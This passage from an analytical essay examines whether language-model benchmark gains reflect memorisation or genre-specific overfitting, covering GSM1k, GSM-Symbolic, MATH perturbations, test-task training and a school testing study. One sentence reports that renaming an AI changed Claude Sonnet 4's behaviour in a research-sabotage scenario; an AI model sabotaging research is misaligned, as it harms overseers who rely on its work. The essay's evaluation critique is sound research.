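A drop in score doesn't prove memorisation either. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that the GSM1k results do not separate contamination from other explanations. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a way to detect contamination from a model's internal activations, lists some of them. The matching may be imperfect, GSM1k may be harder in some way that nobody measured, or the models may have overfitted to GSM8K's surface conventions. The paper proposes first checking whether superficial features can tell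 the two sets apart. If they do no better than chance, imperfect matching becomes less likely.

### A closer match and larger gaps

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for replicas. They accept a replica only if four statistical tests fail to distinguish it from the original:

- Models from before the original's release must score about the same on both sets.
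- A language model trained to separate the two sets must do no better than chance.
- People who see two old questions and one new one must not be able to pick out the new one.
- The new questions must be about as similar to one another in meaning as the old ones are.

When they applied their tests to GSM1k, they found evidence that it differed from GSM8K.

Their own replica covers part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It passed all four tests. The trained classifier was right 53.7% of the time (chance is 50%), and people found the new question 31.3% of the time (chance is 33.3%). Yet some of the 20 models scored up to 16 points lower on the replica. GPT-4 lost 11.1 points and GPT-3.5 lost 13.1, although neither had shown a clear drop on GSM1k.

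The type of question may explain the difference. A model that has learned arithmetic can work out the answer to a new word problem, but learning that one popular belief is false does not help it much with another, so memorised answers would raise scores more on TruthfulQA. Some of the gap could also come from a difference in difficulty. Two of the three older models in the difficulty check had margins of error of 7 to 8 points, so the check could have missed a moderate difference, though probably not one of 16 points.

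Haimes and colleagues argue that a comparison with a proper holdout could reveal whether the public benchmark had influenced any aspect of a model's development. This seems too strong. If a developer used TruthfulQA scores to choose a training method that makes models wary of questions about popular beliefs, the model would also do better on the replica, so the comparison might not reveal that influence. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that matching a dataset closely also reproduces its biases. A closer match lets one attribute a gap to the old items more confidently, but it also cancels out more of any advantage on the family.

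### What equal scores can show

GPT-4o's scores of 93.1% and 92.9% are good evidence that it wasn't relying on memorised answers to GSM8K. With tests of this size, its true advantage on the old items could be up to about 2 points if the two sets are equally difficult. The scores also show that GPT-4o can solve new problems of this kind, but they are much weaker evidence that it would do equally well on arithmetic that doesn't come as a school word problem.

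GSM1k follows the conventions of school math word problems by design. Its problems usually provide all the necessary numbers and ask for a single result, and the instructions required every answer to be a positive whole number. A model that had learned to recheck its work whenever it got a fraction would have an advantage on both tests, but would lose it when splitting a real restaurant bill, where the answer is often a fraction and the tip may not be given.

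The standard prompt may add to the problem. On both tests, its five GSM8K examples show the model what such problems look like and how to lay out a solution. This could help a model recognise the genre if it has already learned it, or pick up some of the conventions if it hasn't. The alternative prompt avoids GSM8K questions, but its examples are about planting trees and eating chocolates, so they belong to the same genre.

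Equal scores can also result from two effects that cancel out. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for methods that try to suppress a model's memorised answers. If a method makes a model too weak on half the questions and too strong by the same amount on the other half, the average looks right even though the method has failed on every question. Something similar could happen with GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues think several Claude models scored higher on it because it is slightly easier than the old test. If it is 2 points easier, Mistral Large's equal scores would hide an advantage of about 2 points on the old questions.

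Zhang and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that the strongest models have small gaps because they may have learned to reason well enough to solve new problems, even if they saw GSM8K during training. Or their developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the data. The researchers lean towards reasoning because Mistral Large is the only Mistral model that, in their view, showed no signs of overfitting. It would be odd for Mistral to clean the data only for its largest model.

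The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 dropped by only 0.9 points with the standard prompt and Mixtral-8x22B by 2.0, and neither drop is clearly different from zero. Still, the argument is plausible. Familiarity with the genre may help a model avoid mistakes, but the model still has to do the arithmetic in an unfamiliar six-step problem. T probably accounts for most of a frontier model's success on GSM1k.

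But we can't infer the size of F from the absence of a gap. Mistral's largest model may simply have learned the genre better than the smaller ones did.

The same ambiguity affects the paper's argument about Phi-2. Although its score dropped by 6 points, Phi-2 solved 50.4% of the new problems, not far behind the 54.4% solved by Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even overfitted models can reason, and Phi-2 can certainly do more than recite answers. However, a small model could also reach this level if its developers had concentrated its training on school-style exercises. Comparing the two models on calculations outside that genre, such as checking a messy expense report, could help tell these explanations apart. If Phi-2 fell far behind there, much of its success on GSM1k would look specific to the genre.

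### GSM1k after its release

Scale AI first published only 50 of the problems. It promised to release the rest when three open models with different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. It retired its leaderboard in January 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6% and four other models were above 95%. Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, now hosts test files that appear to date from about March 2025.

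Models trained since then may have seen GSM1k. Hou and colleagues point out that any rebuilt test faces this risk once it is public. But researchers still use GSM1k as a clean comparison. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used it because some general chat models, called SDAR-Chat, were beating the paper's specialised reasoning models on GSM8K. The chat models scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K but 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k, which the paper attributes partly to familiar patterns from the training data. The paper also says the GSM1k problems could not appear in existing training data, but that has not been a safe assumption since their release. If some of them had leaked, the true gap would probably be larger than the paper measured.

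GSM1k is now of little use for the strongest models. Scale AI's leaderboard covered models only up to 2024, and the leaders were already close to the maximum score. A model that solves 97% of GSM1k can score at most 3 points higher on GSM8K, even if it has memorised every answer. *Excess Separability*, from August 2026, plans to use GSM1k only with small open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. A replica study of current frontier models would have to start from a harder test.

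## New values in a fixed template

Writing a replica such as GSM1k by hand is expensive. Turning an old problem into a template and having a computer fill in new names and numbers is cheaper. The resulting items are closer to the old ones than a replica's items are, because even the sequence of calculations stays the same. A model that has learned to solve one old problem can solve every new version of it if it does the arithmetic correctly, so the method may reveal that a model relied on the old values but not that it relied on the old solution.

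### How GSM-Symbolic works

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started from 100 questions drawn at random from the GSM8K test set. In each question they marked the names and numbers that could vary, gave each one a list or range of permitted values, and added conditions to keep the answer sensible, often that a division must come out whole. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, a later study that uses these templates, print one about a cook. Slightly reworded, it is:

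> NAME peels *a* FOOD per minute and sautés *b* FOOD every *t* minutes. How many minutes does she need to peel and sauté *n* FOOD?

Here *a* runs from 4 to 15, *b* from 20 to 50 in steps of five, *t* from 5 to 20, and *n* from 60 to 200 in steps of ten. Both *a* and *b* must divide *n*. The answer is always *n*/*a* + (*n*/*b*) × *t*. Two items from this template could be:

- Sophia peels 5 shrimps per minute and sautés 20 shrimps every 8 minutes. How many minutes does she need to peel and sauté 100 shrimps?
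- Claire peels 8 clams per minute and sautés 40 clams every 17 minutes. How many minutes does she need to peel and sauté 200 clams?

Sophia needs 20 + 5 × 8 = 60 minutes, and Claire needs 25 + 5 × 17 = 110. The template allows clams as a food to peel, although people don't peel them. The conditions permit about 2,100 combinations of numbers, not counting changes to names and foods.

Mirzadeh and colleagues automatically checked each template, for example to confirm that no original value remained in the fixed text and that the original values still produced the original answer. They also read ten random samples per template. After testing the models, they re-examined any question that fewer than two models had solved. They drew 50 samples from each of the 100 templates, for a total of 5,000 items, or 50 test sets with one item from every template. They tested 25 models, from small open ones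 to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the 50 new sets. Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the new sets. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed (95% and 94.9%). Scores also varied across the new sets. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the difference was about 15 points.

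Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into training data. They tested the effect of changing only the names, only the numbers, or both. When only the names changed, the original score was near the middle of the distribution of new scores. Changing only the numbers lowered the average and widened the spread, and changing both lowered the average further.

Changing the names or the numbers in a template doesn't cleanly test for memorisation. New names don't change the correct answer, so a model could still give it from memory. New numbers make the memorised answer wrong, but they also change the arithmetic, so a clean test would need numbers exactly as easy to work with as the old ones.

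### How much of the drop is chance

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) argues that the variation between sets is unsurprising. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability 0.791, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209), or 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation for Gemma2-9B was 3.0 points. Fifty draws with a standard deviation of 3.0 typically span 13 or 14 points, so a range of more than 12 needs no special explanation. The observed standard deviation is below 4.1 because every set uses the same templates, and a template that the model always or never solves adds no variation.

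In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a student who truly understands a question should solve it every time, at least when only the names change. On this view, any variation is a bad sign. That seems a fair standard for perfect understanding, but a model can fall short of it without having memorised anything.

Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's original score with its average on the new sets, treating the two as independent samples. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new items, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results look unreliable. In the published table, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same averages and standard deviations on the new items as their instruction-tuned versions, even though their original scores differ by 17 and 13 points. This is probably a copying error.

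However, their test is also too cautious, because it doesn't account for the old and new items coming from the same templates. A better comparison treats the originals as a fifty-first set. Gemma2-9B's 87% is then 2.6 standard deviations above its average, which is unlikely to be chance. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% is 1.7 above, which is less clear. The count of 21 models out of 25 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those had slightly easier numbers by chance, almost every model would do better on them.

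Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. They fitted a regression that gives each template its own baseline difficulty and estimates whether new values change the odds of a correct answer. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted it on 2,000 random resamplings of the templates. Eight models showed a significant effect before correction for testing 20 models at once. The other 12 may still have had a small advantage on the originals, since 100 questions are too few to rule one out.

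### Larger numbers

The original questions did have easier numbers. In the example that Mirzadeh and colleagues use to introduce their method, a child has 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls. The template allows between 100 and 500 toys and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it could never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models make mistakes in additions of different lengths and used those error rates to estimate the effect on this template. Even with perfect reasoning, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was less than a point.

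Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they widened the ranges of values slightly to get enough valid combinations, but they doubt that this mattered much. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new items. For a solution with four equations, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, much less than the 8-point drop it showed.

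Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers had shifted upwards across the whole dataset. They measured a question's numerical load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The load is 4.9 for Sophia's cook problem and 6.0 for Claire's. When they included this measure in their regression, the effect of new values was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

Phi-2 did significantly worse on new values when it had to calculate in words, but not when it could write a short program and leave the arithmetic to the computer. Its drop was also larger on GSM-Symbolic (almost 12 points) than on GSM1k (6 points), whose builders had matched the size of the answers. If memorised solutions were the main cause, the drop should be smaller on GSM-Symbolic, because a memorised solution should help more with the same problem in new numbers than with a different problem. The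 two drops are too imprecise for a firm conclusion, but both observations point to difficulty with arithmetic.

Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, showed little or no sensitivity to larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues could explain these two models' drops only by patterns learned in training. But the drops were no longer significant when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt. The familiar prompt may have triggered familiar solutions, or the models may just be sensitive to formatting.

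### Added clauses and irrelevant clauses

The GSM-Symbolic paper also makes two other kinds of change. Its P1 and P2 variants add sentences that change the answer, and a separate dataset called GSM-NoOp adds irrelevant sentences. Later discussions sometimes confuse the two. Mondorf and colleagues, for example, describe the sentences added in P1 and P2 as irrelevant.

In one template, the solver calculates the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. The P1 version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the price to $24. P2 also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers it to $18. M1 removes a clause instead. These variants are new templates because the original sequence of calculations no longer gives the right answer.

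A GSM-NoOp item keeps the original calculation and adds a statement that should not affect it. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives some of the average scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues report, in percent.

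| Model | Original 100 | New values | P1 | P2 | NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Accuracy falls much more on P1 and P2 than on new values, but these larger falls are weaker evidence of overfitting. Mirzadeh and colleagues see a sign of pattern matching in the fact that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps seems to grow, but they also note that one clause can add several steps. The standard phone problem takes four calculations and the P1 version takes seven. If a model gets each step right with a fixed probability, its accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps, even if it has never seen a similar problem.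 A model that had memorised the two-rate solution would also fail on P1, so the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. The harder versions are solvable, since o1-preview did about as well on them as on the originals.

GSM-NoOp is the most interesting of the three changes because it tests a convention of school word problems, which rarely contain a number that the solver should ignore. A model may therefore learn to use every number. Like a habit of distrusting fractions, this habit would still help on fresh test items but fail on practical questions. The drops of up to 65% on GSM-NoOp are consistent with such a habit. They persisted when the researchers showed some of the models eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers and without the distracting clause.

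Readers also expect a speaker to mention things for a reason, an objection that *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, takes up. Researchers reran the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp items, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by nearly as much as in the original study. A different model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117 of them. In a question about a later period, it accepted the remark that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February. It rejected a remark that three of Qasim's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could reasonably change his total. On the approved questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and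 none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but it probably overstates the effect. The judge was also a language model, and if it shared the tested models' tendency to use every number, it would tend to label clauses ambiguous where those models went wrong. Filtering would then remove genuine mistakes along with unfair questions. A second judge, a Claude Opus model, kept more of the clauses (36%), with the same result, but it could share the same tendency. Human judges would be more convincing. Some errors in the original examples are also hard to blame on ambiguity. One question asks what Liam should pay for school supplies now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

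### Easy and hard values in one template

The comparisons so far have been between averages, but items from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. Claire's problem requires the same steps as Sophia's, yet 5 × 17 is a little harder than 5 × 8. To examine how large such differences can become, Mondorf and colleagues tested seven open models on 100 templates from GSM-Symbolic and 200 more from finance and engineering.

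The researchers' measure of difficulty depends on the model. They recorded the model's average internal activations while it wrote 200 correct solutions to items from a template. An item counts as difficult if the activations for its solution are far from those for the correct solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher difficulty score than a randomly chosen right one 80% of the time. The researchers then searched for difficult items by changing one name or number at a time, keeping the 16 most difficult versions, and repeating. After six rounds, the model solved none of the versions kept for a typical template.

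Random sampling missed most of these failures. Compared with the original GSM8K problems, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell by 2.2% on randomly sampled items and by 9.0% on all the items the search tried. For Llama-3.2-3B, the falls were 9.7% and 17.6%. The accuracy of the most robust model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell by only 2.3% even on the searched items, but it solved 42% of the hardest 5%.

Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the failures may come from reliance on superficial cues and possible contamination. But the search was designed to find failures, and it would find some in any model that makes occasional mistakes, whether or not the model had seen GSM8K. The result is more useful as a warning about generating new items from a template. Two batches from one template are comparable only if the tester draws the values in the same way, and a model with a good average on random items may still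 usually fail on some combinations of values. Safety templates may have the same problem, since changing the AI's name alone altered Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in a research-sabotage scenario.

### Keeping or breaking the solution method

MATH is a benchmark of competition problems harder than those in GSM8K. In early 2024, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*) turned 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into short programs. Each program generates a new version of the problem and calculates the answer. The researchers planned to keep the programs private and release three new sets of problems, which they call snapshots, every quarter.

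One problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters containing EE. The answer for a string of *n* letters is (*n* − 2)/*n*, which is 5/7 for SIXTEEN. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

Srivastava and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the model gets the original and all three snapshots right. Their "reasoning gap" is the percentage by which this stricter accuracy falls below accuracy on the original problems. It ranged from 58.35% to 80.31%, and they interpret a gap of 100 as full memorisation. But an unreliable model would have a gap even if it had memorised nothing. If a model that has solved an original solves each snapshot independently with probability *q*, the gap is 1 − *q*³. With *q* = 0.9 the gap is 27%,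 and the reported range corresponds to *q* between 0.75 and 0.58. The researchers used simple prompts without step-by-step reasoning, and expected better prompts to reduce the gaps.

Some of the researchers' examples are better evidence of memorisation than the gap is. One MATH problem asks for all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2. The correct answer is −2 and 1, but the official answer is only 1. Some models gave the official answer, then stopped matching it when the researchers tested corrected versions with new values. These models may have missed −2 on their own, but copying seems at least as likely.

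The paper also argues that a model which solves a problem in several snapshots probably reasons properly, but this does not follow for every problem. A model that had memorised the rule (*n* − 2)/*n* for this puzzle would pass every current and future snapshot without understanding why the rule works, but would fail if the question asked about three E's.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) uses simple perturbations, which alter a problem but leave its solution method intact, and hard perturbations, which change the problem so that the method no longer works. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that both kinds start from problems at MATH's highest difficulty level. An easier MATH problem asks which value of *x* minimises *x*² − 14*x* + 3. A student may have learned to halve the 14 and answer 7. This shortcut still works if the problem is changed to *x*² − 18*x* + 5, where the answer is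 9. Changing *x*² to *x*⁴ breaks the shortcut, although the text differs by a single character. The student then needs calculus or another method that handles fourth powers.

In these terms, new values in GSM-Symbolic and in functional MATH are simple perturbations. They can expose a model that has memorised the answer, but a model that has memorised the method still passes. With the clauses added in P1 and P2, the original method no longer works. In GSM-NoOp it still works, but the question makes it look as if the method has to change.

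Changing a problem so that the original method fails can therefore detect overfitting that fresh values do not remove. But *MATH-Perturb* acknowledges that its hard versions also require harder skills, so a lower score on them is ambiguous in the same way as a lower score on P1. Comparing scores on the hard versions with scores on unrelated problems of equal difficulty could resolve this. A model that did clearly worse on the hard versions would probably be applying the old method where it no longer works.

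### Training on some templates and testing on others

Training a model on items from known templates avoids guesswork about what it has seen. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 10,000 P1 problems from 50 templates and fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on them. The model improved slightly on P1 problems from other templates but got worse on P2 problems, which have one more clause. A test made only of P1 problems would have shown the improvement and missed the decline, however often its items were replaced. Family-level overfitting would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the experiment covered one model and the changes were small.

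Mondorf and colleagues obtained a much larger gain. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic items that the model had initially got wrong, using 70% of the templates for training and 15% for the final test. Accuracy on the test templates rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of these items, and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third. The test templates were not used in training, so the model must have learned something more general than the solutions to particular problems.

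It is less clear how general the 14-point gain is. The final test covered only about 15 templates, all derived from GSM8K, and the training solutions followed the same step-by-step style as the test problems' official solutions. The gain could come from more reliable arithmetic, which would also help with tasks like calculating a restaurant bill, or from greater familiarity with how GSM8K problems are put together. Both would raise scores equally when the same templates are filled with new values.

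## Training and coaching aimed at a test format

The fine-tuned models in the last experiments had been trained on problems very similar to those in the test. Developers also prepare models more broadly. For example, when an important benchmark is multiple-choice, they may add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, which need not come from the benchmark. Teachers prepare pupils for tests in much the same way, and education researchers were measuring the effect long before language models existed.

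### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test in training a model. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike contamination with the benchmark's own questions, which researchers agree is wrong. For example, Qwen's developers included instructions with answers in the pretraining data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The term also covers choosing a data mix by its benchmark scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did.

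To measure the effect, the researchers compared 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023 because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored an average of 19 points higher on GSM8K and 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

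The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was small and not statistically significant on either test, because the older models had gained much more from the extra training. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. The researchers also measured how much the newer models had raised the best score available for a given amount of computing power. After the extra training, this improvement was a sixth as large.

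In a second experiment, the researchers checked the explanation by recreating the gap. They fine-tuned older models on the practice material and compared them with the same models without that fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had a lead similar to that of the newer models, and the lead disappeared when both groups received further practice.

A fairly small amount of practice changed what models appeared able to do. Older models began to score above chance on MMLU at roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to do so at roughly the scale of a model with 410 million. The smaller models had presumably already learned some of the answers but could not give them in that format.

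The experiment most relevant to fresh items used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge, which has school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. They are usually scored without showing the model a list of options. Instead, the scorer calculates how likely the model is to continue the question with each possible answer, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models gained an advantage about as large as the one they had on MMLU. The researchers also scored MMLU without listing the options, and the advantage there became small and non-significant.

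Since the questions stayed the same, memorised questions or greater knowledge probably don't explain the newer models' lead. The lead extended to questions from two other benchmarks when they were in multiple-choice format and disappeared when the format changed, as we would expect from family-level overfitting. Replacing every MMLU question with a fresh multiple-choice question would probably have left the newer models' 7-point lead intact.

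### What equal practice leaves open

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 problems can teach an older model mathematics as well as the format. The newer models may have learned the same mathematics earlier, so their 19-point lead may have been real ability that the older models then acquired too. Either way, most of the lead would probably have carried over to new word problems, because 19 points is much more than any model lost on GSM1k. However, the two studies tested different sets of models.

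Models with equal scores after equal practice may also perform differently on other material. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. On the collection used for training, all fourteen fine-tuned models predicted better than the best model without fine-tuning, but on held-out experiments only three did. Fine-tuning nearly erased the advantage of larger models on the training collection but preserved most of it on the held-out experiments. The paper attributes the limited transfer to held-out experiments to the range of experiments in training, but acknowledges that the training method could be responsible instead.

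Scores in the GSM8K comparison rose steadily with computing power, so the models did not become interchangeable in this way. But the newer models could still be better at kinds of mathematics that neither GSM8K nor the practice problems cover.

Equal practice also requires suitable training data, which may be expensive or unavailable. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the benchmark itself. The model trains on one randomly chosen question, then practises on the rest by reinforcement learning. The mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA ranked the same models quite differently before this practice, but their rankings agreed much better afterwards. This supports the view that unequal familiarity distorts comparisons, though agreement between two similar benchmarks is little evidence of performance outside the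 genre.

A more direct check is to train on one task and test on others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) does this for programming. Fine-tuning on one kind of coding task, such as repairing faulty code, improved performance on that kind in all six settings, but it did not consistently improve performance on other kinds across 18 comparisons. A developer who tested the repair model only on new repair tasks could easily mistake its gains for a general improvement in coding ability.

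### More levels from the same generator

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether enough varied practice would solve the problem. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent has to get past obstacles and collect a coin. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like and test the agent on ones it has never played.

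VentureBeat's *OpenAI's CoinRun tests the adaptability of reinforcement learning agents* describes nine trained agents. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, while the ninth trained on roughly 2 million and never saw the same one twice. Agents with few training levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew, but some overfitting remained even at 16,000. The ninth agent did best on new levels.

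An agent that does well on new seeds has learned more than a list of levels. But the same generator made the training and test levels, so they share rules about how the agent moves, which obstacles it meets and where the coin is. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of the level. An agent could learn only to run right without dying and still succeed on every new seed. It would fail if another generator put the coin on a side platform halfway through. Testing on another million CoinRun levels could not distinguish this agent from one that looks for the coin. In the variance model, these levels are extra items in a single family.

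Some evidence suggests that changing a generator affects how well agents perform. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* mentions agents in an earlier game framework that did poorly at difficulty settings they had not seen in training. Cobbe and colleagues also describe a benchmark that alters internal settings of six classic environments and tests agents outside the range used for training. Testing outside that range is harder than using new seeds, but it still keeps most of the original game.

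For language models, the range of tasks also seems to matter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that when researchers aimed the pretraining data at one benchmark at a time, each benchmark's score was highest, or tied for highest, with the data aimed at it. Targeting Winogrande, a test of language understanding, also raised scores on another language test but lowered them on MMLU. As researchers added more benchmarks of different kinds to the target, scores on benchmarks outside it stayed flat at first and then rose.

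*GDPevo* reports a similar result for agents that learn from experience. In each group of tasks, an agent studies five tasks from a simulated business and then attempts five new ones from the same business. This raised scores on the new tasks by up to 16.44 points. But lessons learned from questions with correct answers sometimes made agents worse at tasks from other groups. Lessons based only on the scores of their own attempts transferred more reliably. New groups are quick to generate, which helps against leaked questions, but finding this difference required tests across groups.

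### A school district changes its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) could give pupils both new questions built like the practised test and a differently built test of the same subject, a comparison that most of the AI studies lack. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district in the United States. The district published its schools' results, and people there considered the tests high-stakes. Until spring 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the paper calls Test C. From 1987 it used a similar product, Test B.

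The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 was average for a third-grader in spring, and each tenth of a point represents one month of schooling. In mathematics, the typical school had a median of 4.25 in the last year of Test C. The median fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced it, partly because the new test compared pupils with a more recent national sample. By 1990 it had risen to 4.3, so the district seemed to have recovered.

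That year, the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The typical school's median in mathematics was 3.83, about four months below the district's result on the same test in 1986. Average minority enrolment in these schools had hardly changed, so the researchers ruled out that kind of demographic change as the reason for the overall decline.

They also gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, which had different questions but the same design. Other pupils took an alternative test that the researchers had built to match Test B and the district's curriculum in content but not in format. It included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one correct answer. Because such questions can be harder, the researchers used results from two other districts to find equivalent scores on the two tests. One of those districts had low-stakes testing, and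 the other had high-stakes testing but did not use Test B.

The table compares each group's result with the same pupils' result on the district's Test B, in national percentile points.

| Test given by the researchers | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Old Test C | −16 | −4 | −13 |
| Alternative test with the same content | −15 | −7 | not reported |

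Mathematics scores were the same on new questions of the old kind, but about 15 points lower on either of the tests that were built differently. If the district had checked its rising scores with a new form of Test B, it would have found nothing wrong.

Suppose a test always asks about fractions by showing shaded shapes. If a teacher spends weeks on shaded shapes, pupils will do well on every new form, because the new items still use shaded shapes. If another test asks them to place a fraction on a number line, those weeks help only to the extent that the pupils learned about fractions in general. Test publishers want parallel forms to measure the same thing, so they keep the features that make this kind of coaching effective. Koretz and colleagues did not observe shaded-shape lessons, but they concluded that teachers must have been concentrating on content specific to Test B.

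The parallel form also helps answer the objection that pupils tried less hard on tests that didn't count. They had just as little reason to try on the parallel form, yet did as well as on the real test. Koretz and colleagues acknowledge that practice from the real test could have hidden a lack of effort on the parallel form, which pupils took a few weeks later. The sample was also small, with at most 136 pupils per subject, and its pupils were stronger in mathematics than those in the other comparisons.

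The schools with the highest scores on Test B were the most suspect. The highest school median in mathematics was 8.4 on Test B but 5.1 on Test C, and one school scored more than three years lower on the old test. Test B's grade-equivalent scale stretches high scores, which may explain part of the difference. Still, anyone who used Test B to find the best school and copy its methods could have copied its test preparation. Similarly, a developer who chooses the highest-scoring model can pass its family-specific habits to the next model.

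The results for reading were less consistent. The median school's reading score on Test B dropped sharply in 1987 and had risen by only one month by 1990. The gap between Tests B and C was small. Perhaps teachers coached reading less, or coaching worked less well for reading.

This was also a preliminary study of one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the claim that high stakes inflate scores, criticizes it for not identifying the district or its tests. This is a fair criticism because other researchers can't check the tests or repeat the study in the same place. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because participation was politically risky, and another of their main sites still withdrew weeks before testing. The evidence would be stronger if the tests were named, but secrecy alone doesn't explain why pupils did equally well on the parallel form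 and much worse on the two others.

### Predictable topics in state tests

Later, under the No Child Left Behind Act, American states had to test pupils every year. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, used results on individual questions from three states to look for signs of coaching. Each question tested a state standard, which is a skill that pupils should learn. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of the test in previous years. The researchers take this as a sign that teachers concentrated on skills they could expect to be tested.

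Another possible explanation is that states test some skills often because they are basic, and teachers would spend more time on those skills anyway. But if the researchers are right, writing new questions each year would not fix the problem as long as the same standards kept coming up.

### When the format is part of the job

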